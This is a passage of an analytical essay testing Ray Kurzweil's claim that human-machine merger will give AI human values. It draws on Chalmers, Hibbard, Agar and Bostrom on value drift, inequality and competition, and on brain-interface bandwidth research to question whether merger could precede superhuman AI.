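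Kurzweil's two arguments are also in tension. His claim that AI will have our values because it will be us requires those values to stay the same as intelligence rises, but his claim that evolution moves toward love implies that they will change. Both could be true if greater intelligence changed only our faults, but Kurzweil would have to explain why it would.

### Whether wiser minds would have better values

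A defender of Kurzweil could appeal to reason instead of evolution, arguing that a mind that understood more might see that some of its goals were bad and drop them. Chalmers traces this dispute to the eighteenth century, when David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all and Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, Chalmers says, an intelligence explosion would lead to a "morality explosion", and the resulting minds would presumably be benign.

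Chalmers leans toward Hume, though he isn't certain. He also points out that, on the Kantian view, a more intelligent mind might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. We would then have less influence over what it wanted, and Kurzweil's promise that the machines will reflect our values would be false even if everything turned out well.

Greater understanding clearly improves some conduct. A villager who helps burn a witch because he thinks she blighted the crops will stop when he learns that a fungus did it. He still wants to protect his family's food, and only his beliefs have changed. But learning about the fungus would not stop a villager who burns her because he enjoys it or wants her field. Intelligence can be expected to remedy cruelty that rests on error. To remedy the other kind, it would have to change what people want for its own sake, and Hume and Kant disagree about whether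 reason can do that.

It is also hard to say who should judge whether a change in values is an improvement. After a hundred upgrades, a woman might stop visiting her brother, who has refused all of them, and explain that she has outgrown that sort of attachment. Perhaps she has, but a woman who had only lost her affection for him would say the same thing and believe it. Any drift in values looks like progress when judged by the values it produces. A fairer test would be whether her earlier self would have agreed to the change after hearing the reasons for it and having time to think them over. This test might reject some real improvements, because people can be stubborn, but it would catch a loss that had no reasons behind it.

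Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, describes one way a mind might become wiser. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), which draws on Wittgenstein and Zen Buddhism, he argues that humans have an innate habit of seeing themselves as subjects cut off from the world. It shows up in puzzles about consciousness and in the fear of death. He thinks the habit evolved because our brains developed to keep a particular body alive, and that few if any people have escaped it.

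An artificial mind might escape the human habit of thinking in terms of a lasting self more easily than a person could. Shanahan adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Campbell and imagines a society of minds that regularly split in two and fuse with one another, but last long enough in between to think a connected series of thoughts. They could still do science, but they would have little use for the idea of a lasting self. Instead of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", they would more naturally say only that there is thought. Shanahan expects such minds to lose the self-centered motives that go with the human habit.

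Even if selfishness is what is wrong with us, this may not help Kurzweil, because Shanahan says an AI is fit for the change because it lacks a biological heritage, not because of its level of intelligence. He says any artificial mind based on the human blueprint would share our limitation. Kurzweil's machines are supposed to be modeled on the brain, and his merged people start out as biological humans. His future Molly can fuse with someone else and still keep her separate identity, which Shanahan's minds would do without.

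Shanahan also does not promise that these minds would be good to us. He considers both the benevolent and the psychopathic AI of popular stories caricatures, and expects these minds to have motives unlike either. He thinks they might not want to reproduce or improve themselves. If they did not care about their own survival, they might also find it hard to understand why we care so much about ours.

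### Enhancing a mind that is already human

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that enhancing human minds would be difficult. He compares it to turning a bird into a Boeing 747 through a series of small changes. Every intermediate creature must be able to live, and the engineers must make the changes to an actual bird without killing it or causing it great discomfort. He doesn't say this is impossible, but he thinks it would be easier to build the 747 and then have it upgrade the bird.

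Enhancement could endanger values in particular because evolution adjusted our emotions to a brain of roughly the present size and speed. Nobody knows what guilt or affection would be like in a brain with a thousand times the capacity, and engineers would find out by changing someone who has to live with the result. Yudkowsky's preferred order, building the 747 before enlarging the bird, also means that someone must first build a very powerful machine that can be trusted to enhance people, so the benevolence question has to be answered before the merger can begin.

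Chalmers is more favorable to enhancement. He sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with superhuman machines: extinction, isolation from the machines, inferiority to them, and integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. Isolation would cut us off from most of what happened in the world, and inferiority would threaten to make our lives much less significant, even if our happiness mattered most to the machines. He would much rather we were the machines' peers, which only integration allows.

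He also gives the most careful version of Kurzweil's claim about values. AI that comes from emulating or enhancing human brains, he writes, is "likely to have the same basic values" as the people it came from. Those values are imperfect, and we would inherit their imperfections, but at least we understand them. He still expects some change. Emulated people who wanted to survive, as we do, might put more weight on the interests of other emulations than on those of biological humans because their circumstances were different. Nothing guarantees that the values of the first enhanced generation will last through all the later ones.

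Chalmers recommends integration largely on grounds of human self-interest, so it matters to his case whether those who integrate remain the same people. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises this question in *Artificial You* (2019). She asks the reader to imagine shopping in 2045 at a Center for Mind Design that sells brain enhancements, including a chip for the mental calm of a Zen master and another for extraordinary mathematical ability. Customers can also buy a bundle of enhancements called Merge.

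Schneider criticizes patternism on the grounds that enhancement changes a person's pattern. If a person has to keep exactly the same pattern to survive, even a small enhancement would kill her. If the pattern can change, the patternist needs to say how much change, or what kind, a person can survive, and Schneider finds no good reason to draw the line in any particular place. A customer who bought Merge might therefore die and be replaced by a more intelligent successor. Schneider doesn't claim to know that this would happen, but she recommends humility and thinks people should be told about the uncertainty before they buy.

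If Schneider is right to doubt that a person would survive the merger, it matters more whether that person's values would. Someone who expects to survive can look forward to the benefits herself. If she won't survive, she is choosing an heir, and her best reason to go ahead is that the heir will look after the people and causes she cares about. She would want good evidence of that before agreeing.

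## Whose values a merged civilization would carry

The woman's heir might keep her values faithfully, but a merged civilization would have billions of such heirs, and the people they came from disagree with one another. Kurzweil imagines such a disagreement in the 2099 chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The law requires people who live as software to keep at least three backup copies of themselves, none more than ten minutes old, and the authorities hold at least one of them. A protest movement wants the right to destroy every copy, and so to die. Molly sympathizes with people's right to control their own destiny, but she considers it a sin to destroy knowledge. The law enforces only the second of these human values.

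When Kurzweil writes that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us", he treats "us" as a single party. Even if a merger preserved everyone's values perfectly, people would still have to decide whose values prevail when those values conflict.

### The wealthy and powerful first

Hibbard raised this problem in October 2005 by asking, "But which of us?" He answered that the wealthy and powerful would merge first and everyone else would follow "later if they allow it."

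He expects unregulated AI to extend existing military and economic competition and to widen the gap between winners and losers. He thinks this will happen whether AI improves human brains, as Kurzweil foresees, or consists of separate machines that serve their owners. Either way, a rich man has access to more intelligence than a poor one and can use it to become richer. Eventually some people would surpass others in intelligence by more than people today surpass their pets, and would still have their competitive instincts.

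Rivals who are nearly equal hold back partly because each could hurt the other. A person with nothing to fear from a rival would lose that reason for restraint.

Kurzweil wants people to keep their respect for human consciousness, but Hibbard thinks that people in a merged civilization would respect one another according to intelligence, much as they now respect other people more than pets. Many pets live well, but an owner decides where a dog lives, whether it has puppies and when a vet puts it down. Kurzweil opens his program for defense with a cheerful remark by the astronomer Seth Shostak, who suggests that perhaps the AIs "will feed us once a week" and points out that humans descend from something like goldfish and haven't killed all the goldfish.

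If merging did pass on human values faithfully, it would also pass on this attitude toward less intelligent creatures. So even if Kurzweil's premise is true, it doesn't answer Hibbard's argument and may support it.

Hibbard makes the same point about power with a comparison to nuclear weapons. The weapons belong to "us" in Kurzweil's sense, but only nine countries have them, and in the United States the president alone can order their use. A farmer in Peru is as human as the president, but the farmer's values don't affect whether anyone launches a missile.

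Hibbard wants democratic countries to manage AI as they manage other dangerous technologies, through regulations that people agree on collectively, with some effort to extend them internationally. He says the public should know about the coming inequality and choose whether to accept it before it develops. He notes that Kurzweil's chapter of replies to critics discusses whether regulation will slow technology down, but not whether AI should be regulated.

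### What buyers would pay for

In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil recommends an open free-market system in which each small step is "subject to market acceptance". He calls the argument subtle, but says such a system will give technology the best chance "to embody widespread human values", and not just those of the people who build the machines. He thinks secretive government programs would inevitably be accompanied by underground work, and that together they would create an unstable situation in which dangerous uses would probably come to dominate.

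Kurzweil doesn't explain how acceptance would transmit values, but the process is easy to imagine. A company might sell an implant that makes some buyers rude to their friends. Those buyers have it removed and warn others, so the company corrects the fault or goes out of business. Its next model builds on the version that people liked. After many rounds the implants suit their owners fairly well, and because each step is small, most of the mistakes are small too. That is an advantage over a laboratory that shows its work to nobody until it is finished.

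But an implant that suits its owner may not suit anyone else. Suppose a company sells two implants for negotiators. One helps its owner find deals good for both sides, and the other helps him detect and exploit the other side's fears. If the second earns its owners more money, more people will buy it. Those who lose to it had no say in the sale, and their best defense may be to buy it too, which the company would count as further acceptance.

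Markets have often left out third parties in this way. Drivers bought leaded gasoline for decades because it stopped their engines from knocking, while the children who breathed the lead were not customers. Some buyers pay to benefit others, such as those who choose fair-trade coffee, but they are usually a minority.

Buyers also count in proportion to what they spend. A customer with $1 million to spend on implants matters as much to the company as a thousand customers with $1,000 each, and people with no money don't matter to it at all. Someone who objects to implants on principle has as little influence as someone who can't afford one. She can decline to buy one, but she can't vote against them as she could in an election, and the company will design its next model for the people who do buy.

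A buyer can also reject only the faults she notices, and she might not notice that she had become less merciful.

The choice between an open market and secret government programs also leaves out the regulation Hibbard proposes, in which public bodies enforce published rules. Kurzweil accepts something like it elsewhere in the same chapter, when he defends genetically modified crops and writes that "obviously safety testing of each product is needed." The case for testing an implant that changes how people think seems at least as strong.

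### The influenza genome

Hibbard also accuses Kurzweil of inconsistency. In October 2005, scientists reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and the US government put its full genome in a public database. In KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005), Kurzweil called this "extremely dangerous" and demanded that the government remove the data. Eight days later, he and Bill Joy argued in The New York Times against publishing the genome. Hibbard concludes that the two men "prefer secretive government programs" for viruses, although Kurzweil must know that AI is far more dangerous.

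The charge is partly unfair. In an extract published by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, Kurzweil and Joy asked for international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a discussion of the proper role of governments, scientists and industry. A passage reproduced on the Politech mailing list shows that they would have let scientists publish particular insights, such as a mutation that may partly explain why the virus was so deadly, without the complete genetic recipe. None of this requires a secret program. They did call for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defenses against viruses, and the original was a secret government program, but they were probably thinking of its scale.

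Kurzweil did not trust open publication of a virus's genome to produce a good result. He wanted scientific bodies to agree on what to withhold, for the sake of people who would never buy or read the data. He could reply that a genome is a single dangerous item, while AI is an entire field with enormous benefits, and that his general policy is to restrict narrowly and leave the field open. That would be consistent, but it would also allow narrow restrictions on AI, such as a ban on implants that let one person control another, and someone other than the customers would have to decide what to restrict.

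### People who do not merge

The people with the least influence on the merged civilization would be those who stay outside it. In the 1999 book's account of 2099, humans without implants cannot "meaningfully participate in dialogues" with those who have them. Molly calls people who still think with their original brains MOSHs, for Mostly Original Substrate Humans, and says anyone doing serious work has to be "on the other side". Her new symphony is too fast for MOSHs to follow and uses frequencies they can't hear. Some composers write music that MOSHs could understand, but they do it for the challenge of working within those limits. When the narrator asks whether anyone plays it for the MOSHs, she says the idea is interesting but not really necessary.

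Molly recently heard a talk by a leader of the Florence Manifesto, a group committed to remaining unenhanced. The leader spoke so well that Molly is sure the woman has at least one implant. Unenhanced people would thus have no influence unless they argued well, in which case they would be suspected of secretly having implants.

The MOSHs could hardly take part in a debate about repealing the law that protects them. The book's chapter on 2009 describes a similar arrangement for an underclass whose skills have fallen far behind. Public assistance and general affluence keep it "politically neutralized". Kurzweil expects both groups to be comfortable but gives them little say.

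The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), argues that a world in which only some people are radically enhanced could lead to a tyranny of posthumans over humans. *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), his summary of the book, defines radical enhancement as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings." Kurzweil is one of the four advocates of radical enhancement the book criticizes. Agar doesn't oppose all enhancement, and in an earlier book he defended parents who want to enhance their future children.

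Bronstein (2010), in *Book review: Nicholas Agar's Humanity's End*, reports that Agar finds no evidence that posthumans would share our values or care about our relationships and culture. People share some kinds of relationship with chimpanzees, but few enjoy others, such as picking lice out of one another's hair. If posthumans surpassed us as far as we surpass chimpanzees, Agar reasons, the two groups could not deal with each other as moral equals, and posthumans might use humans as mere means.

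Medical research is one of Agar's examples. People who expect to live a very long time have more to lose in a dangerous trial, so they would have a reason to test treatments on unmodified people instead. Suppose a posthuman has a thousand years left to live and an ordinary forty-year-old woman has another forty. Anyone who counted only years of life would think it worthwhile to sacrifice up to twenty-five such women to save one posthuman.

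Agar argues that those who favor radical enhancement should have to show that the good outcomes they expect are very probable, not just possible. This standard is demanding, and people would have gone without many good technologies if they had applied it to every new one. It is more reasonable when the people at risk are not the ones who expect to benefit.

The comparison with animals is also limited, because people don't base respect on intelligence alone. A baby is less capable than an adult chimpanzee in many ways, and a man with advanced dementia may not recognize his own daughter, but most people would be horrified by the idea of experimenting on either. Merged minds that kept human values might treat the unenhanced as people treat frail parents. Kurzweil's insistence on the word "us" could help, because minds that regarded the unenhanced as part of "us" might extend the same protection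 to them. But being human has not always been enough to protect people. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilized more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labeled feebleminded.

*Could it be permissible to prevent the existence of morally enhanced people?* makes a different objection to Agar, which is that humans have a reason to prevent the existence of enhanced people only if those people would harm them impermissibly, and people whose morals had also been enhanced would be unlikely to do that. This may be right about moral enhancement, but Kurzweil expects people to buy mostly memory, speed and intelligence.

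Even morally excellent posthumans might be dangerous to us if their moral status made the harm permissible. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, defends the possibility of "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons, and argues that it would be bad to create them. If he is right, post-persons might be justified in treating us as conscientious scientists treat laboratory mice. The philosopher Allen Buchanan holds that no moral status is higher than personhood, so enhancement could raise a being to that level but no further. On his view, enhanced beings would owe us the same respect as before, though they might not give it.

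James Hughes, a sociologist who favors enhancement, expects the enhanced and unenhanced to live together in a democracy, united by their common personhood. Agar doubts this would happen, since people today don't let chimpanzees vote. In *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, Hughes asks whether it would be acceptable for some posthumans to remove all their fellow feeling for mere humans. He thinks that keeping our descendants capable of solidarity will require limits on what people may do to their own minds. A market in which each customer chooses for herself would not impose them.

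### Kurzweil's reply on inequality

Many people would stay unenhanced without having chosen to. Bronstein points out that the world's poor, who can't afford to avoid even malaria, would have no access to enhancement and so no choice about it.

Kurzweil answers this worry in chapter 9 of the 2005 book, under the heading "The Criticism from the Rich-Poor Divide", by arguing that information technologies soon become almost free. At first a new device works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a little better and is merely expensive, and later it works well and is cheap. In films made a decade earlier, a portable telephone showed that a character was rich or powerful. By 2005 cell phones were common in parts of rural China where most people had farmed by hand two decades before. AIDS drugs, which he counts as an information technology, once worked poorly and cost tens of thousands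 of dollars per patient per year. They now worked reasonably well and cost close to a hundred dollars in poor countries. He adds that the economist Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that eight measures of inequality among the world's people had all declined over a quarter of a century.

This is a good answer to the fear that only the rich will ever have implants, because cell phones did eventually reach most of the world. It is a weaker answer to Hibbard, who worries about what the first people to merge will do with their lead.

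Kurzweil estimates that a new technology takes about ten years to pass from rich early adopters to nearly everyone. He expects this lag to shrink as the rate of progress doubles each decade. The table, based on his figures, shows two measures of the early adopters' lead.

| Year | Lag | Lead if capability doubles every year | Lead in years of progress at the 2005 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10 years | 1,024 times | 10 × 1 = 10 |
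| 2015 | 5 years | 32 times | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 2025 | 2.5 years | about 6 times | 2.5 × 4 = 10 |

If capability keeps doubling once a year, a shorter lag between early and late adopters cuts the early adopters' lead from about a thousandfold to about sixfold, which strongly supports Kurzweil. But he expects the lag to shrink because everything is speeding up, so latecomers would always be behind by the equivalent of ten years of progress at the 2005 rate. He also says that machine intelligence in the brain will "at least double" each year, which leaves room for faster doubling. If the doublings sped up in step with everything else, early adopters would keep a lead of about a thousandfold, although latecomers would wait less time to reach any given level.

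Low prices also don't make people equal. A billionaire's phone is not much better than a clerk's because neither needs to make calls a thousand times faster. But when people compete, as in a lawsuit, it helps to have more intelligence than the other side, and someone who can spend a thousand times as much can buy about a thousand times as much computing.

Prices don't always fall without a struggle, either. Kurzweil calls it tragic that rich nations did not do more to share AIDS drugs with Africa, where millions died. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered Médecins Sans Frontières a combination treatment for $350 per patient per year. Pharmaceutical companies were then suing the South African government over a law that would have let it import cheaper medicines, though they soon dropped the case. Hibbard's phrase "if they allow it" fits this delay, and people who merged first would be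 much better than drug companies at protecting an advantage.

Kurzweil also answers Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, who had warned that most Americans would not "simply sit still" while an elite uploaded itself into a "cyberspace paradise". Kurzweil says that augmentation won't be reserved for an elite, and that if there is a debate, the augmented will win it because they "will be far better debaters." He is probably right that they would win, but winning through superior ability wouldn't show that their values are better or that the losers have consented. His prediction does support Hibbard's view that the public should choose before the gap in ability opens.

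### Competition among merged minds

Even if implants were free and everyone merged on the same day with decent values, competition could still determine which of those values lasted. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticizes what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution's past success gives us good grounds to expect it to keep leading somewhere desirable.

Bostrom thinks life's past success may owe a lot to luck. Even if life had died out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, any observers would live on one of the others and look back on a long history of success. He focuses more on the possibility that traits we value might stop being useful.

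Bostrom's first scenario begins with uploads, people whose minds have been moved into computers. They find it cheaper to rent a module for arithmetic than to learn it themselves. Later they rent modules for language, and then for making decisions about their personal lives. Some prefer to do their own thinking, as people today enjoy growing their own vegetables, but they're less efficient and lose out over time. Bostrom accepts that minds organized roughly like ours might be the most efficient, though he sees no compelling reason to expect it. The result could be a rich society full of structures more intelligent than anything that exists now, none of them conscious. He doesn't mind machines replacing biological humans, but he thinks it would be a disaster if nobody were left to enjoy the wealth.

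In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but only work. Humor, love, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and Bostrom asks why we should be confident that they will keep doing so. The most successful minds of the future might spend all their time on drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Software can copy itself quickly, so these changes might not take long. Suppose one upload in a million cares only about multiplying and doubles its numbers every month, while the others double once a year. The fast copiers would make up half the population in less than two years. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be much shorter, days or less. The population would then grow faster than the economy, and average income would fall until minds could barely afford to run. Even if the others survived, they would control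 an ever smaller share of the world's resources.

Play and art show off ability, as a peacock's tail does, but Bostrom doubts that this would make them last. Uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could confirm a mind's abilities by inspecting it directly, much as lenders already trust a bank statement more than an expensive watch.

These scenarios apply to Kurzweil's open market, and Bostrom doesn't expect a market to protect the minds we value. The more productive minds might rob the others, or influence governments to pass laws in their own favor. Later generations might not keep the first generation's values. And even if a million people wanted playful, loving minds to exist in the distant future, each would know that her own contribution made almost no difference and would spend her money on something else.

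Bostrom proposes changing which kinds of minds succeed, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that still live for their own enjoyment. A country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. He therefore thinks that if competition does lead toward these outcomes, only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent them. He says we have no strong reason to believe that competition will or won't lead there.

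A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful machine or a moral code that everyone shared and enforced. It could interfere very little with most people's lives. But it would have to decide which kinds of mind to subsidize and which to tax, and a dictator and an elected parliament might decide very differently.

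## Whether merger would come before superhuman AI

All of these scenarios assume that people have already merged their minds with machines. By Kurzweil's own dates, machines reach the human level before that happens. Merging therefore would not protect people from a machine that becomes very capable before anyone has merged with it.

### The gap in Kurzweil's calendar

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, when he thinks intelligence will have grown a billionfold. He expects people to begin merging with machines long before 2045. In chapter 6 of the 2005 book, he writes that the most important use of "circa-2030 nanobots" will be to expand our minds by merging them with nonbiological intelligence.

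| Date | What Kurzweil expects in the 2005 book | Distance from human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 2025 | Nanotechnology that can build products molecule by molecule | 4 years before |
| About 2029 | Human-level AI | |
| About 2030 | Nanobots begin to expand human minds | 1 year after |
| Early 2030s | One year's new computers match the capacity of all human brains | A few years after |
| End of the 2030s | The machine part of people's thinking begins to predominate | About 10 years after |
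| 2045 | The Singularity | 16 years after |

By Kurzweil's estimate of how fast new technologies spread, nearly everyone else would get brain nanobots a little under two years after the first users. Most people could then have them by about 2032, three years after the first human-level machine.

A lot could happen in three years if the machines improved quickly. Kurzweil writes in chapter 5 that a more intelligent process "will inherently outcompete one that is less intelligent", and during those years the people without nanobots would be the less intelligent process. In chapter 3 he calculates that in the early 2030s the world will build between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>29</sup> calculations per second of new computing capacity each year. The lower figure equals his estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains, and he adds that machines always work at full capacity, while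 people use theirs poorly.

Kurzweil counts all of this computing as "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence", although most of the computers would presumably sit in buildings rather than in people's heads. If every computer counts as part of us, superhuman AI can never come before merger, because no machine is ever separate from us. Someone living without an implant in 2031 might not consider those computers part of themselves.

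Kurzweil's original schedule included some margin for safety. He expected nanotechnology to arrive a few years before strong AI, so engineers would have had time to work on brain nanobots before any machine could rival human intelligence. That margin has gone, and as of late 2026 no one has built a nanobot of this kind.

One obstacle is the blood-brain barrier, the unusually tight lining of the brain's capillaries, which keeps most substances in the blood from reaching the neurons. Kurzweil estimates that a nanobot would have to be no more than twenty nanometers across to slip through, and a machine that small could not do much. He suggests that a larger one could stay in the capillary and push a thin arm through the lining, or break through and repair the hole behind it. He took these proposals from designs on paper, and engineers would still have to show that billions of such machines could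 do this safely in a living person.

Kurzweil also considers the possibility that superhuman AI comes before the merger. He writes that such an AI could solve any remaining design problems in nanotechnology. That would speed up the merger, but people would first need an AI they could trust to design the devices in their heads, as in Yudkowsky's plan to build superhuman AI before enhancing humans.

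### Why Kurzweil expected people to keep up

In chapter 5 of the 2005 book, under the heading "Runaway AI", Kurzweil answers the argument that strong AI might leave everyone behind almost at once. He first states the argument much as I. J. Good did, with each cycle of self-improvement taking less time than the last.

Kurzweil calls his own view "only slightly different". He accepts the logic but thinks the timing is wrong, because human-level intelligence has limits, as the roughly six billion people alive when he was writing showed. He imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Even with a template of the brain, they would not get very far, and they would probably struggle to build a simple computer. Making them think faster and remember more would not immediately help.

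A hundred scientists and engineers with the right training would do better. If machines matched a hundred such people, then a thousand, then a million, all thinking much faster than humans, intelligence would eventually accelerate rapidly. But a machine that has just passed the Turing test is more like the shoppers, because it would still need to acquire every technical skill and combine them with a vast amount of knowledge. Kurzweil therefore expects the 2030s to be a period of "consolidation".

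At the end of the chapter, he adds that the scientists and engineers who expand machine intelligence will have minds greatly amplified through "an intimate merger" with it. So people would keep pace partly because the machines start slowly and partly because the engineers improve along with them.

As the shoppers show, being as clever as an average person doesn't make anyone an AI researcher. But as Kurzweil points out later in the chapter, machines have never acquired abilities in the same order as people. By his account, they began with professional skills, such as proving theorems, and only gradually moved toward the language of a child. In 1979, experts compared the treatment advice of MYCIN, a program for infectious diseases, with that of human doctors. MYCIN did at least as well as any of the doctors, though it could not hold an ordinary conversation.

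Kurzweil also discusses a test that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum proposed, in which a machine has to pass for an elite scientist when another expert in the field questions it. He says machines that pass this test will be able to improve their own designs, and he expects them to pass it in at least some disciplines at about the same time as they pass the Turing test. If computer science is one of those disciplines, the machines never go through a stage like the shoppers'. His timing works only if machines pass in computer science later, and he gives no reason to think they would.

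Going from one machine engineer to a million would also be quick. Kurzweil thinks the first might get the equivalent of a twenty-year education in weeks, and other machines could then copy what it had learned. By his figures, $1,000 will buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s, enough for ten human brains, so enough for a million would cost $100 million. This leaves out electricity and assumes software as efficient as he expects, but a government or a big technology firm could afford even ten times that price.

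A defender of Kurzweil could say that thinking is only part of research. New chips need factories, experiments take time to run, and a million copies of one engineer would share the same blind spots. These are good reasons to doubt that a human-level machine would become superhuman within days, but they apply at least as strongly to merging. Engineers can test a new program in an afternoon, while doctors may have to wait years to learn whether a new brain implant causes scarring or changes the patient's personality. Merger would come first only if these delays slowed AI more than they slowed brain implants, and the opposite seems more likely.

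An essay on Kurzweil's own website, *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?*, predicted that synthetic AI, which engineers build without copying a brain, would arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. This is a serious objection to his timeline. In his 2005 book, strong AI and the merger both depend on nanobots in the brain, so they would arrive close together. If engineers can build strong AI without brain scans, they don't have to wait for nanobots, and AI could arrive decades before the technology to merge with it.

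In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave reasons to expect brain-computer interfaces to develop slowly. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, so healthy people would want a large benefit before they agreed to it, and they can get most of what an implant offers from devices outside the body. Someone who wants to look something up doesn't need an implant, because the eyes already send the brain millions of bits per second. Bostrom thought making sense of data was harder for the brain than receiving it. He also noted that each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, so an implant couldn't simply copy one person's concepts into another's brain. He expected machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence by other routes.

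### Where the two technologies stand

Measured progress in AI has been fast. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 it put the best model at about an hour and found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months for six years. Later models have gone far past an hour. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Most people could not solve one. These results don't show that a machine can do everything a person can, but they fit the pattern of expert skills arriving early.

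Brain-computer interfaces have also improved, from a much lower starting point. Neuralink, which Elon Musk helped found in 2016, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. The implant, called the N1, has 1,024 electrodes that can record from neurons, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023). The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed below the shoulders in a diving accident, learned to move a computer cursor with his thoughts well enough to play chess and video games. By September 2025, Neuralink said that twelve people had its implant.

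The company reported that Arbaugh reached 8 bits per second on a standard test of cursor control, which measures how quickly and accurately the user selects targets. Its own engineers scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Before Arbaugh reached 8, some of the threads that carry his electrodes had pulled out of his brain and his control had worsened. The company then improved its software, and he soon exceeded his earlier scores with fewer working electrodes.

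Other groups have decoded speech. In 2023, Francis Willett and his colleagues at Stanford University reported on a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When she tried to talk, their system turned the activity of her neurons into text at 62 words per minute, compared with around 160 in ordinary conversation. It got about a quarter of the words wrong when it could choose from a vocabulary of 125,000.

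These devices can transform a patient's life by restoring abilities that other people already have, but they don't add to what the user can think. The merger that Kurzweil forecast for 2030 requires something closer to a second brain.

Neuralink also has only twelve users. If that number doubled every year, it would reach a billion after about 26 years, in the early 2050s. Starting from a hundred users would save only about three years. To reach a billion by 2045, the number would have to multiply by about 2.5 every year for twenty years. To reach it by 2030, it would have to multiply by nearly 40 every year. A device that needed no surgery could spread much faster, as phones did, but it would have to be developed first.

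### A faster cable to a slow mind

Musk's case for brain implants rests on speed. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Bownds (2025) reproduces a passage from *Scientific American* that describes Musk's complaint as a "bandwidth problem": our thoughts seem much richer than anything we can say or type in the time available. On this view, people fall behind machines because speaking and typing are slow, and an implant would let them catch up by conveying their thoughts without that delay.

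In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that the mouth and fingers are not what slows us down. They measure behavior in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. An expert typist produces 120 words per minute, which at five characters per word is ten keystrokes per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which puts the typist's output at about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist hits each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

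To see whether her fingers were the limit, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The solver studies the cube before putting on the blindfold, so observers can time the looking separately from the turning. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In a recent world-record solve, the inspection lasted about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Even pure thought seems no faster. In the game of Twenty Questions, a player has a few seconds to think of an object, and a good guesser can identify it with about twenty yes-or-no answers, or about 20 bits.

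The senses take in far more. Zheng and Meister estimate that one light-sensitive cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye have a capacity of about 1.6 billion bits per second, more than a hundred million times what the typist produces.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. The same paper lists 28 to 45 for reading English, 39 for speech in seventeen languages and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects at a glance. Some of the higher figures come from very short stretches of behavior, which miss much of the predictability of longer ones. Even if the true limit were 50, an implant that removed every delay outside the brain would make people only a few times faster. Machines can exchange data millions of times faster than 50 bits per second.

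By this measure, the Stanford patient's 62 words per minute is about 5 bits per second, ignoring errors, and ordinary speech is about 13. Arbaugh's 8 bits per second, from a somewhat different test, is in the same range. The best interfaces are therefore already within about a factor of three of the rate at which a healthy person communicates without one. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that someone writing through a Neuralink device with a huge number of electrodes might communicate about as fast as someone on the telephone.

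Matt Angle, who founded the implant company Paradromics and so has a financial interest in the answer, concedes most of this and accepts a limit of tens of bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that the devices still need to record a great deal of data. A speed camera has to take a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a license plate. In the same way, an implant may have to record thousands of neurons to work out a single word.

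Angle also thinks that a person's experience is much richer than her decisions. He imagines a game in which a player sees a picture of a cat or a dog and throws a basketball into the left hoop for a cat and the right hoop for a dog. Each picture calls for one bit. A paralyzed player could send that bit through a simple device and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun. This is a strong reason to build high-capacity implants for people who want to see or move again. It gives Musk little help, because it concerns how life feels, not how fast anyone can think. Angle adds that if the body can already do more than the mind asks of it, our thinking may be the "best candidate for replacement."

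*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) finds more room for improvement. An implant can correct errors, predict the next word and bypass damaged nerves, all of which produce real gains. The brain may also contain a faster stream of plans and meanings that is never spoken, but nobody has measured how fast such a stream would be.

Evolution gives some reason to doubt that the brain could run much faster. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume while their rhythms have stayed much the same. Jiang cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that muscles may help to set the pace, since the proteins that contract them are broadly similar in all mammals. A brain that has always had to control a body at this speed would have gained little from thinking a thousand times faster.

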